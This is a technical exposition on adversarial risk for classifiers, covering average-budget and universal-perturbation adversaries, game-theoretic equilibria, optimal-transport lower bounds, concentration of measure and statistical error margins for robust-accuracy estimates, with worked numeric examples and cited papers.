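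Suppose four inputs lie 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.45 from the boundary, and an input counts as an error once it reaches the boundary. If each input can move at most 0.1, the adversary can cause an error only on the closest one. If only the average movement is limited to 0.1, the adversary can move the inputs a total of 0.4. Moving the three closest to the boundary uses 0.35 and leaves 0.05, a ninth of the distance from the last input to the boundary. If the adversary may split that input's mass, it can move a ninth of it to the boundary, for a risk of (3 + 1/9)/4, or about 78%. Splitting helps here because it lets the adversary use the whole 0.4, but it doesn't help under a per-input limit.

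An adversary with an average budget of ε is at least as strong as one with a per-input limit of ε. If no input moves farther than ε, the average distance moved cannot exceed ε, so the average budget allows every strategy that the per-input limit allows. Tu and colleagues use this fact to bound the adversarial risk by the worst risk in the W₁ ball. The two adversaries can be equally strong. For example, if all four inputs were exactly 0.1 from the boundary, either adversary would flip them all.

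A W₂ budget, which limits the root mean square of the distances, lies in between. In the example, the squared distances can add up to at most 0.04. The two inputs that need the smallest perturbations use 0.025 of this, and the remaining 0.015 is enough to move two thirds of the next input's probability mass, so the risk is 67%.

For linear regression, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, derive an exact formula for the W₂ adversary. The model predicts a number y as x·θ, the loss is the squared error, and r = y − x·θ is the error on the original input. With Euclidean distance, the two risks are

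- per-input limit: E[ (|r| + ε‖θ‖₂)² ]
- W₂ budget: ( √E[r²] + ε‖θ‖₂ )²

The per-input line follows from the dual-norm argument. When expanded, the per-input and W₂ risks differ only in the middle term, which contains the mean of |r| for the per-input risk and its root mean square for the W₂ risk. The root mean square is never smaller than the mean, and they are equal only if |r| is the same for every input. For errors of 0 and 2 with equal probability, ‖θ‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the per-input risk is 2.21 and the W₂ risk is about 2.29. The W₂ adversary does better because it moves inputs with large errors farther than those with small errors.

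The difference is much larger in image classifiers. Bai and colleagues attacked robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Average accuracy was 57.66% under the per-input limit and 45.46% under a W₂ budget of the same size. The lower figure required changing the loss that the attack maximizes, so that the attack stopped perturbing images the network already misclassified and used its budget on the others. With the unmodified loss, accuracy was 79.00%, higher than under the per-input limit even though the adversary had more options, which shows that a poor attack can make an average-budget adversary seem much weaker than it is.

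Bai, He and colleagues later found a similar difference in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which tested five networks with 20-step attacks. Accuracy was between 57% and 71% under the per-input limit, and 14 to 18 points lower under the W₂ budget. They then trained all five networks further against the W₂ adversary. Each improved against that adversary, but three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points of accuracy under the per-input limit. These three had originally been trained on additional images, which the further training left out.

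### What the average-budget adversary must know

Mehrabi and colleagues also give a general formula that shows how the adversary divides its budget. For W₁, the worst risk is

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε + E[ sup over x′ of ( ℓ(f(x′), y) − γ‖x′ − x‖ ) ] }.

γ is a penalty per unit of distance, so the adversary moves an input only if the loss increases by at least γ times the distance moved. In the example with four inputs, the minimum is at γ = 1/0.45, or about 2.22, where flipping the farthest input increases the loss by exactly the penalty. The term γε is 0.222, and the four inputs contribute 0.889, 0.667, 0.667 and 0, with a mean of 0.556. Adding γε to this mean gives 0.778, as before.

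The best multiplier depends on how far all the other inputs are from the boundary, so this adversary, unlike the per-input one, has to know something about the distribution. Even for a fixed classifier, its risk on a sample is also lower on average than its risk on the population. For any fixed multiplier, the expression in braces has the same expected value on a sample as on the population, but minimizing over the multiplier separately for each sample can only lower the average.

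For example, suppose half of the population lies 0.05 from the boundary and the other half 0.15. An average budget of 0.1 is just enough to flip every input, so the population risk is 1. A sample of one input has risk 1 if the input is at 0.05 but only 2/3 if it is at 0.15, which gives an average of 0.83. The population risk is higher because the adversary can use the budget left over from close inputs on more distant ones, which it can't do with a single input.

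Average budgets can also account for sampling error, even when there is no attacker. In the earlier four-point sample, the population was 0.46 away in W∞, because a little mass had to travel that far, but it is only about 0.18 away in W₁. A W₁ ball of radius 0.18 around the sample therefore contains the population, and the worst risk in that ball is an upper bound on the population's clean risk. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, note that W∞ balls usually need too large a radius for this purpose. They combine a per-input limit for the attacker with a W₁ ball for the sampling error.

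The combination is harder to use in high dimensions. Bai and colleagues cite a bound on the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample and its distribution that shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the input dimension, so with d = 3,072, more data barely reduce the bound.

### One perturbation for every input

A *universal perturbation* is a single vector that the adversary adds to every input. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the usual definition, a vector within the allowed norm that changes the classifier's prediction on most inputs from the distribution. The adversary can compute it once and apply it to new images without further search.

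For this adversary, the maximum is outside the average. On a sample it solves

max over δ in the ball of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

which no longer splits into n separate problems. Against a linear classifier, the best perturbation is the same for all inputs with label +1 and has the opposite sign for label −1. One vector can therefore do as well as the per-input adversary on one class, but it then raises the margins of the other class. This is why a common shift achieved only 0.05 against the threshold at 0, half of the per-input adversary's 0.1.

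A universal perturbation also has to work on inputs that the adversary did not use to compute it, so this adversary has the same sampling problem as a learner. Write R(δ) for the population risk when every input moves by δ, and Rₙ(δ) for the risk on the sample. For a fixed classifier and a fixed δ, the expected value of Rₙ(δ) is R(δ). Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Taking a maximum is a convex operation, so

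E[ max over δ of Rₙ(δ) ] ≥ max over δ of R(δ).

Let δ₀ be the best vector for the population. On every sample, the best vector for that sample does at least as well as δ₀, and δ₀ achieves its population value on average over samples. The adversary's best result on a sample therefore overstates, in expectation, what any single vector can achieve on the population. The vector the adversary found may do worse on the population than δ₀.

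Both effects appear with the threshold at 0 and ε = 0.1. On the sample −0.62, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.55, a shift of −0.1 causes one error in four, a risk of 0.25. On the population, no shift applied equally to all inputs gives a risk above 0.05. A shift of −0.05 gives the same sample risk as −0.1 but a population risk of only 0.025, and the adversary cannot tell from the sample that the larger shift is better.

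The overstatement shrinks as the sample grows. In this example, the expected best risk on a sample is 0.1 for n = 1, when a universal perturbation is the same as a per-input one. It falls to about 0.062 for n = 100 and 0.051 for n = 10,000, compared with a population value of 0.05.

For images, a counting argument gives a sufficient sample size. If an adversary changes each of 3,072 values by a whole number of brightness levels between −8 and 8, it can choose from 17^3072 vectors δ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 is far from its expected value. Summing this bound over all the vectors shows that about 1.74 million images are enough for the sample and population risks to be within 0.05 of each other for every vector at once, with probability 99%. The argument works for any fixed classifier, however complicated, because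 the adversary chooses only the 3,072 entries of δ.

In practice, far fewer images can be enough. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, computed universal perturbations on training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested them on 50,000 other images. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 10/255. A standard method that maximizes the average loss changed 90.33% of the predictions of the network ResNet152 when it used 10,000 training images, but only 18.87% when it used 500.

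Sampling error may not explain all of that drop. With the batch size and number of passes Zhang and colleagues report, a search on 500 images updates the perturbation only 80 times, compared with 1,600 times on 10,000 images. Their own method makes the task harder during the search by first adjusting the network and the images slightly so that the network is more confident in its predictions. It reached 83.92% with the same 500 images. These are all rates on new images, so they measure how well the perturbations work but not how much the original sample overstated their success.

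A universal perturbation may also have to work on a network that the attacker cannot inspect. Zhang and colleagues computed a vector for ResNet152 from 10,000 images. It changed 92.90% of that network's predictions but only 50.09% of the older AlexNet's. More images from the same distribution would not necessarily help, because the attacker's uncertainty is about the classifier.

### The ball as a model of an attacker

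Real attackers do not have to stay inside a norm ball. Yin and colleagues mention attacks that rotate or shift an image, or change the area around the main object. Such changes can be large in every norm and still leave the image easy to recognize. Shifting an image with a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by the full range of 0 to 1, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ limit. Low adversarial risk within the ball therefore does not guarantee protection against these attacks.

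The mismatch can be worse outside photography. Mehrabi and colleagues give as examples malware that a classifier labels as legitimate and voice commands that people cannot hear or understand. Someone who disguises malware needs the program to keep working, and a limit on the distance between two lists of numbers does not capture that requirement. The white-box assumption instead overstates what many attackers can do, since they know less about the classifier than the formula allows.

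The choice of norm and radius is also partly arbitrary, and it affects which classifier looks better. The two linear classifiers above are equally robust in ℓ2 but differ by a factor of ten in ℓ∞, so anyone who reports only one norm is in effect choosing which kind of change counts.

The ball is useful because it makes the risk well defined and claims about it checkable. Anyone can verify that a proposed adversarial example is within the allowed distance by computing one norm, without asking people whether two images look alike. Two research groups that use the same norm, radius and test images are measuring the same quantity. Mathematicians can also prove results about a ball, such as the exact formula for linear classifiers. *Certification* methods prove for a given image that no point in the ball changes the prediction.

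This supports a limited use of the ball, as a test that a robust classifier should pass. If shifting every pixel value by a few brightness levels changes a network's classification, the network has a fault whether or not an attacker would choose that method. The ball can also describe measurement errors of bounded size in the inputs, which Selvi and colleagues point out lead to the same training problem.

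The definitions do not require a norm. Each input can have any set of allowed replacements, such as all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees, and the adversary's problem still splits into one search per input. An evaluator who knows what real attackers do can replace the norm ball with such a set and average the worst losses over a sample or a population as before. However, the dual-norm formula no longer applies, and the results cannot be compared with published results at standard radii.

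## The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach

In the threshold example, every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has a population adversarial risk of 0.1. A more complicated classifier, such as one that switches its answer several times near 0, might do better. To find out, we need the lowest adversarial risk that any function from inputs to labels can reach, even if the learner choosing it knows the distribution D. With two classes and the 0-1 loss, this lowest risk depends only on how much of one class lies within 2ε of the other. The same calculation on a sample often gives a much lower number, and on the CIFAR-10 training images at the usual radius it gives zero.

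### The order of play

The learner and the adversary play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a classifier f, the adversary picks a distribution D′ that it can reach by moving each input at most ε, and the outcome is the error rate of f on D′. In the definition of adversarial risk, the learner moves first and the adversary responds. If the adversary had to commit first, the learner could pick the best classifier for the perturbed distribution. The two versions of the game have these values:

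- learner first: min over f of max over D′ of the error rate of f on D′
- adversary first: max over D′ of min over f of the error rate of f on D′

The second value is never higher than the first, because the learner can only benefit from seeing D′ before choosing. The difference between them is the *duality gap*.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the order matters. The two classes are equally likely. All inputs with label −1 are at 0, while half of the inputs with label +1 are at −1 and the other half are at 1. The adversary may move each input by up to 1. The learner has two classifiers, a left one that predicts +1 only below −1/2 and a right one that predicts +1 only above 1/2. Each has a clean risk of 1/4, because it misclassifies the +1 inputs at the opposite end.

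Both classifiers predict −1 at 0, so the adversary moves every positive input there and makes all of them errors. It can send the negative inputs to either end, or half to each. The learner can use one classifier or toss a fair coin between the two. This gives the following error rates:

| | All negatives to −1 | All negatives to 1 | Half to each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
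| Right classifier | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Coin toss | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If the learner commits to one classifier, the adversary sends the negatives to the end where that classifier predicts +1, and every input is misclassified. If the adversary instead commits to one end, the learner picks the other classifier and the risk falls to 1/2. The coin toss keeps the risk to at most 3/4, as long as the adversary knows only the odds and not the result. The adversary can keep the risk to at least 3/4 by sending half of the negatives to each end, so neither player gains from moving second when both randomize.

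The value of 3/4 depends on the learner having only these two classifiers, because a classifier that always predicts +1 has an adversarial risk of 1/2. The adversary's strategy moves the positives to 0 and the negatives to the two ends, so a learner who saw this distribution and could use any classifier would make no errors. An adversary who has to commit first against such a learner should instead make the classes coincide, by moving the positives to 0 and leaving the negatives there. Every classifier then has an error rate of 1/2, so with all classifiers available the value is 1/2 in either order, and neither player needs to randomize.

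### When equilibria exist

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is *pure* if the learner uses a single fixed classifier and *mixed* if the learner draws one at random.

Pydi and Jog prove that, for two classes and the 0-1 loss in d-dimensional space, a pure equilibrium exists when the learner may choose any measurable decision region. The equilibrium consists of one classifier and, for each class, one perturbed distribution. The duality gap is then zero, and randomizing over classifiers can't lower the risk.

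The threshold example has such an equilibrium. The learner uses the threshold at 0, and the adversary moves positive inputs down by 0.1 and negative inputs up by 0.1. On the resulting distribution, the two classes have equal density between −0.1 and 0.1, where they overlap. The overlap has probability 0.2, and every classifier gets half of it wrong, so no classifier has an error rate below 0.1. The adversary cannot raise the error rate of the threshold at 0 above 0.1. A classifier that switches its answer several times therefore has no advantage over this threshold.

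In more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, Pydi and Jog show that the duality gap is still zero. A best decision region may not exist, however, so they guarantee only *approximate* equilibria, in which each player could gain at most an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy. They contrast this with an earlier proof that no equilibrium exists when the adversary is penalized for moving inputs instead of facing a fixed limit.

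A learner restricted to a class of classifiers may need to randomize, as in the example with the left and right classifiers. Meunier and colleagues prove that randomizing closes the duality gap for any such class and any number of labels, provided that the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous in the input. Under these conditions, the adversary always has a best distribution. The learner has a best mixture if the class is finite, or if it is compact and the loss is also lower semi-continuous in the classifier's parameters. Otherwise the learner can only come arbitrarily close to the lowest risk. The 0-1 loss is generally not lower semi-continuous in the parameters, since it jumps when a score crosses zero.

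Randomizing among classifiers can give a lower adversarial risk than the best of them gives alone, because one classifier may get a perturbed point right when another gets it wrong. This isn't possible without an adversary, because the average of several clean risks can't be lower than the smallest of them.

With three classes, even a learner with a free choice of classifier may need to randomize. For example, suppose three equally likely classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε in Euclidean distance. The balls of radius ε around any two corners overlap, but no point lies in all three balls, since the centre of the triangle is about 1.1ε from each corner. A fixed classifier can protect at most one class, because its label in the overlap of two balls is wrong for at least one of the two classes. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 2/3. A learner who guesses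 evenly between the two possible classes in each overlap has an expected loss of 1/2 on every input.

### Matching opposite classes within 2ε

Suppose a positive input and a negative input are at most 2ε apart. The adversary can move both to the point halfway between them, where any fixed classifier gives them the same label and so gets one wrong. To measure the total error this forces, we pair as much of the positive class as possible with negative inputs at most 2ε away, using no probability mass twice. Under this attack, every classifier errs on at least half of the paired mass.

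Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show that for two equally likely classes this bound is exact:

lowest adversarial risk = ½ (1 − D_ε).

D_ε is the smallest fraction of one class that can be left unpaired. It is the optimal transport cost of turning one class distribution into the other when each unit of mass that moves farther than 2ε costs 1 and the rest costs nothing. Pydi and Jog extend the result to classes of unequal size, where the lowest risk is the largest amount of probability in the positive class that we can pair with an equal amount in the negative class within 2ε.

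The pairing argument shows only that no classifier can do better. To see that some classifier does this well, write p₊ and p₋ for the distributions of the two classes. By Strassen's theorem, D_ε equals the largest possible value of

p₊(A) − p₋(A widened by 2ε)

over all sets A. Now take a set A and let the classifier predict +1 at every point within ε of A and −1 everywhere else. The adversary cannot cause an error on a positive input in A, since the whole ball around it lies in the region labelled +1. Nor can it cause an error on a negative input more than 2ε from A, since it can't move that input to within ε of A. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

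½ [ 1 − p₊(A) + p₋(A widened by 2ε) ],

and the best choice of A brings this down to ½(1 − D_ε), or arbitrarily close to it.

In the threshold example, 2ε is 0.2. We can pair each positive input u between 0 and 0.2 with the negative input u − 0.2. A positive input above 0.2 has no negative input within 0.2 of it, so the largest pairing covers 20% of each class, and the lowest risk is half of that, or 0.1. For the other half of the argument, let A be the inputs from 0.2 to 1, which contain 80% of the positive class. Widening A by 0.2 adds no negative inputs except the boundary point 0, which has zero probability. The construction gives the threshold at 0.1, which has an adversarial risk of 0.1.

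Once ε reaches 0.5 in this example, all of the positive class can be paired with negative points within a distance of 2ε. The formula then gives a lowest risk of 1/2, so a constant classifier, which has that risk, becomes the best choice.

Bhagoji and colleagues also show that linear classifiers are optimal for Gaussian classes. For two equally likely spherical Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 4 apart, the linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the centres has a clean risk of 2.3%. An adversary with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 effectively moves each class half a unit closer to the boundary, which raises the risk to 6.7%, the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach in this example.

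A lower bound over all classifiers also applies to every trained network, as long as the loss is the same. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies other losses, such as cross-entropy, for which there had been little work on computing sharp bounds. With several classes, the adversary may gain by moving examples from more than two classes to the same point, so considering classes in pairs is no longer enough.

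### Matching on a sample

The formula holds for any distribution, including the empirical distribution of a sample. Draw an edge between every positive example and every negative example at most 2ε away from it. A *matching* is a set of edges that share no examples, and

lowest empirical adversarial risk over all classifiers = (size of the largest matching) / n.

Each pair in the largest matching forces at least one error, so no classifier's adversarial risk on the n examples can be lower than the number of matched pairs divided by n. A classifier can reach this bound because of König's theorem, by which the largest matching in a graph whose edges run only between two groups has the same size as the smallest set of examples that touches every edge. Outside that set, no two examples with opposite labels are within 2ε of each other, so their balls don't meet and a classifier can label each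 ball correctly, making errors only on examples in the set.

The number of edges can exceed the number of forced errors. If one positive example is within 2ε of two negative ones, there are two edges but only one forced error, because a classifier that errs on the positive example can still classify both negatives correctly under every allowed perturbation.

In the four-point sample from earlier, the closest inputs with opposite labels are −0.31 and 0.04. They are 0.35 apart, more than 2ε = 0.2, so the graph has no edges and the lowest empirical adversarial risk is zero, which the threshold at −0.2 achieves. On the population, the lowest adversarial risk is 0.1.

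Whatever the distribution, the expected lowest risk on a sample is no higher than the lowest risk on the population, because the learner fits the classifier to the sample. The same reasoning applies to universal perturbations, except that there the adversary fits its choice to the sample. In the threshold example, the expected lowest risk is zero for n = 1. For n = 2, the two inputs have opposite labels and lie within 0.2 of each other with probability 0.01. Even the best classifier then gets one of the two wrong, so the expected lowest risk is 0.005, compared with 0.1 on the population.

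In high dimensions, the shortfall can persist at any realistic sample size. Suppose each input is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1 and a fair coin decides its label. Every classifier has a risk of at least 1/2 on this population, even without an adversary. With a max-norm radius of 8/255, two examples with opposite labels conflict only if they differ by at most 16/255 in every coordinate. In 10 dimensions, a sample of 50,000 contains 0.44 conflicting pairs on average, so the lowest empirical adversarial risk is usually zero. In 3,072 dimensions, a conflict is so improbable that no sample anyone could collect would contain one.

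The sample value is still useful as a lower bound. Replacing one example changes the size of the largest matching by at most one, so it changes the lowest empirical risk by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability that such a quantity is far from its mean, then implies that with 50,000 examples the sample value exceeds its expected value by more than 0.0068 with probability at most 1%. If the largest matching gave a sample value of 5%, we could conclude with 99% confidence that every classifier has a population adversarial risk of at least 4.3%, but a sample value of zero would give no positive lower bound.

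### Distances between image classes

Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes whose balls touch at the usual radius, so the largest matching at that radius is empty. The first edge appears at a radius of about 27/255, half the smallest distance they measured between images of different classes. Below that radius, some classifier has an empirical adversarial risk of zero on the training images.

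One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training image in the max-norm. A training image that the adversary has moved by 8/255 is still much closer to its original than to any training image of another class. This method works for any labelled collection with the same spacing, including one with random labels, so its success on the training images is no evidence of how accurate it is on new photographs.

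Bhagoji and colleagues applied their framework to CIFAR-10 and two simpler data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), to compare the lowest possible loss with the loss of robustly trained networks. But Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) that this work does not establish how the transport cost on a data set relates to the transport cost on the underlying distribution. The coin-toss example shows that the two costs can differ as much as possible.

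The measured distances therefore rule out unavoidable conflicts between CIFAR-10 training images as the reason robust networks make errors on those images at 8/255. It is still unknown whether such conflicts explain errors on other photographs.

### How the lowest risk varies between samples

The lowest adversarial risk varies between samples of the same size n. A quantity satisfies a *central limit theorem* if, for large n, it follows a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove such theorems for the lowest risk over all classifiers, including those that assign probabilities to the classes. The theorems don't cover a network trained by gradient descent.

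They also replace the hard limit of ε with a cost for moving inputs. The value of their game on a distribution D is

min over f of max over D′ of { error rate of f on D′ − cost of turning D into D′ }.

A typical penalty is (distance/ε)^p with p greater than 1, averaged over the inputs. As p grows, the penalty shrinks toward zero for moves shorter than ε and grows without bound for moves longer than ε, so the game approaches the one with a hard limit.

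The reason for this change is that the lowest risk can jump under the hard limit. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a radius of 1 in the ℓ1 norm. The adversary can move all three classes to the origin, so the learner can only guess among them and the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third class starts any farther left, the adversary can no longer move it to the origin. Only the first two classes can then be confused, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3.

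Their main theorems require a cost that is continuous, symmetric and strictly convex in the displacement, and that grows faster than the distance. The pth power of the Euclidean distance meets these conditions when p is greater than 1, but powers of the max-norm distance are not strictly convex, because changing a coordinate other than the largest one can leave the cost the same. The theorems therefore don't cover the most common setting for images, a hard limit on the max-norm distance, because both the hard limit and the norm violate the conditions.

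The first theorem shows that the difference between the lowest risk on a sample and the *expected* lowest risk for samples of that size, multiplied by √n, converges to a normal distribution with mean zero. The theorem assumes that the transport problem has a unique *optimal potential*, a function that describes how the lowest risk responds to extra probability at each labelled input. The variance of this function gives the variance of the normal distribution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities and connected supports, as long as the adversary's best attack does not confuse all of the data with the other class.

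A bell curve around the expected sample value doesn't measure how far that value is from the population value. In the coin-toss example with the hard limit, the sample value hardly varies, yet it is wrong by 1/2. The second theorem uses a population value as the centre, but only after adding smooth random noise to the inputs of both the sample and the population. It also requires that the data not be spread too widely. The noise changes the distribution, so this theorem gives the error in estimating the lowest risk for noisy inputs rather than the original ones.

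Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the best classifier for a sample performs on the population than the best classifier for the population itself. The bound is proportional to the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. If the data have a finite third moment, its expected value shrinks like

- n^(−1/2) in one dimension,
- n^(−1/2) √log(1 + n) in two dimensions, and
- n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions.

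As with the earlier bound for average budgets, more data barely reduce this bound when d = 3,072. The true difference may shrink faster, since this is only an upper bound. For bounded data, the exponent depends on an intrinsic dimension of the distribution, which may be far below the number of pixel values if photographs occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space.

### Concentration of measure

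The matching formula gives a high risk only when the classes lie close together. Another argument does not use the labels and starts from the fact that real classifiers make some errors. In certain high-dimensional distributions, almost every input lies close to any region that has a noticeable probability, a property called *concentration of measure*. If a classifier errs on 1% of such a distribution, the adversary can move nearly all other inputs into that 1%.

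The argument counts an error when the prediction at the moved point differs from the *true label at that point*, so it departs from the fixed-label convention. A perfect classifier has no error region and an adversarial risk of zero, however large the ball. For a classifier with a clean risk of at least α, the adversarial risk is at least

h(α, ε) = the smallest probability of E widened by ε, over all regions E with a probability of at least α.

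For a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of d directions, a classical theorem shows that, among sets of equal probability, half-spaces grow the least when widened by a given Euclidean distance. This gives h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the one-dimensional Gaussian. An error region with probability 1% grows to at least 50% at ε = 2.33 and at least 99% at ε = 4.65. These radii don't depend on d, while the length of a typical input grows like √d. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical input has length about 55, so a change of less than a tenth of that length is enough to cause an error on almost every input.

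Not every distribution behaves this way. In the threshold example, widening an error region at one end of the interval by 0.1 raises its probability from 1% to only 6%. Whether concentration limits robustness for photographs therefore depends on their distribution, which we know only through samples.

Estimating h from a sample raises the same problem as the matching. If no two images in the sample are within ε of each other, a region made of small neighbourhoods around some of them doesn't reach any others when widened by ε. There would then appear to be no concentration. To avoid this, Mahloujifar and colleagues allow only regions with a simple shape. For max-norm attacks, they cover dense clusters of images with T boxes and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value of h if the number of boxes and the sample grow together,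 with at least T⁴ examples for T boxes. When they tried regions defined by neural networks, for which they had no such theorem, the results on the sample and on new data differed widely.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the researchers searched for a region that contained at least 5% of the training images and grew as little as possible when widened. With 40 boxes, widening the region increased its share of the training images from 5.55% to 13.69%, and its share of the test images from 5.94% to 18.13%. Even with this restricted family of shapes, the training images understated how much the region grew. The 18.13% figure may also be slightly too low, since the researchers chose the number of boxes using test results.

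To compare the region with a real network, Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with the region's size set to the clean error of the 2018 version of Mądry's adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10, that network had a clean error of 12.70% and an adversarial risk of 52.96%, while the best region they found had an adversarial risk of 29.21%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the adversarial risks were much closer, at 10.70% for the network and 8.28% for the region.

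The search may not have found the best region, so the true limit set by concentration could be even lower than 29.21%. Concentration therefore can't explain why the CIFAR-10 network failed on more than half of the images. The gap is even larger for Euclidean attacks, where a region covering 5.14% of the images grew to only 5.83% at a radius of 0.49. However, these results establish only what concentration permits. A classifier based on one of these regions would have to predict the correct label everywhere outside it, and Mahloujifar and colleagues do not claim that any algorithm can learn to do this.

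Networks have improved since then. The best of the five that Bai, He and colleagues tested in 2025 kept about 71% accuracy at the same radius, an adversarial risk of about 29%. This matches the 2019 estimate almost exactly, but that estimate applies only to classifiers with a clean error of at least 12.70%. The limit is lower for newer networks that make fewer errors on clean images.

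## Estimating the adversarial risk of a fixed classifier

If a classifier is chosen without using the sample, its empirical adversarial risk is an average of n independent losses, so the usual error margins for averages apply. The lowest possible adversarial risk is much harder to estimate because every sample has its own best classifier. For a fixed classifier, the harder part in practice is finding the point with the highest loss in the ball around each input.

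### The margin for held-out examples

Fix a classifier f and let Zᵢ be its adversarial loss on the example (xᵢ, yᵢ). Since Zᵢ depends only on f and on that one example, the n losses are independent and have the same distribution. The expected value of each is, by definition, the population adversarial risk, so

E[ (1/n) Σᵢ Zᵢ ] = population adversarial risk.

The empirical adversarial risk is therefore an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that its average over samples equals the population adversarial risk. The threshold at 0 has a population adversarial risk of 0.1 when ε = 0.1. A sample of four inputs gives an empirical risk of 0 with probability 66%, 0.25 with probability 29%, and a higher value otherwise. Weighted by probability, these values average to 0.1.

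The argument fails if f was chosen using the same examples, because each loss then depends on the whole sample. In that case the estimate is usually too low. The argument also fails if the adversary's budget limits the average perturbation size across inputs, because how far it can move one input then depends on how far it moves the others.

Under the 0-1 loss every Zᵢ is 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

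P( |empirical − population adversarial risk| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), or about 1.36/√n. With 10,000 held-out examples the margin is 1.4 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is 4.3. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The formula does not depend on the radius ε or the dimension d. A larger ball can raise the risk, and more pixels can make the worst point harder to find, but each example still contributes a single 0 or 1. The bound for the universal perturbations discussed earlier was 1.74 million images because the estimate had to hold for every possible vector at once, whereas here it has to hold for only one classifier.

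Hoeffding's inequality holds for any value of the risk, so its margin is somewhat conservative. With 10,000 examples and a risk near 30%, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 from Hoeffding's inequality.

Published evaluations often use fewer examples. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tests each network on 1,024 validation images, for which Hoeffding's margin is 4.2 points. A "±" in a table of results may instead describe variation between training runs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports one method's accuracy as 44.79 ± 0.23%, where 0.23 is the standard deviation over three random seeds. When all runs are tested on the same images, their standard deviation doesn't include the error from testing on only those images.

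### Three errors in one figure

Papers usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of test examples on which an attack found no error. If the attack finds an error whenever one exists within the perturbation bound, this share equals 1 minus the empirical adversarial risk. The reported figure can differ from the classifier's robust accuracy in deployment because the sample is finite, the attack missed some errors, or the test examples come from a different distribution than the deployment inputs.

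All three can occur with the threshold at 0. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 inputs uniformly from −1 to 1, and 108 of them lie within 0.1 of the threshold. The evaluator's attack mistakenly tries moves of only up to 0.05 and causes 51 errors. In use, the inputs turn out to be uniform from −0.5 to 0.5, where the adversarial risk is 0.2. The reported risk of 5.1% is 14.9 points too low:

- The attack missed 57 of the 108 errors, which lowers the figure by 5.7 points.
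- The sample contains slightly more inputs near the threshold than expected, which raises it by 0.8 points.
- The risk on the test distribution is 10 points lower than the risk in use.

A larger sample from the same distribution would shrink only the 0.8-point error. The missed errors always make a classifier look more robust than it is, while the other two errors can make it look either more or less robust.

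A change of distribution can be hard to notice. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) used data from 12 flights of a small remotely piloted aircraft to fit a model that predicts a range for its lift. The true lift fell outside the range for 1.36% of 5,000 held-out points from those flights and for 1.92% of 5,000 points from four other flights under nominally identical conditions. The difference is only slightly larger than chance would explain if all the points were independent. Points from the same flight resemble each other, so even with many points, four flights are weak evidence about future flights.

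Campi and colleagues also prove a bound for cases where the change is limited. If the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most μ, then for any radius R,

clean risk in use ≤ adversarial risk at radius R on the original distribution + μ/R.

The average distance moved is at most μ, so at most a fraction μ/R of the probability can move farther than R. The adversarial risk at radius R bounds the error from the rest. With μ = 0.001 and R = 0.02, μ/R adds 5 percentage points to the bound. The same argument bounds the adversarial risk in use if R is replaced by R + ε in the adversarial risk but not in μ/R.

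Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models train on such large and overlapping collections of text that a held-out iid test set, the starting point for estimating adversarial risk, "no longer really exists".

### Attacks and certificates

An attack gives only a lower bound on the adversarial loss, because a failed search does not rule out an error somewhere in the ball. Certification gives an upper bound. A certificate proves that the loss on an example is 0, but the loss on an example without one may be 0 or 1, so the upper bound counts every such example as an error.

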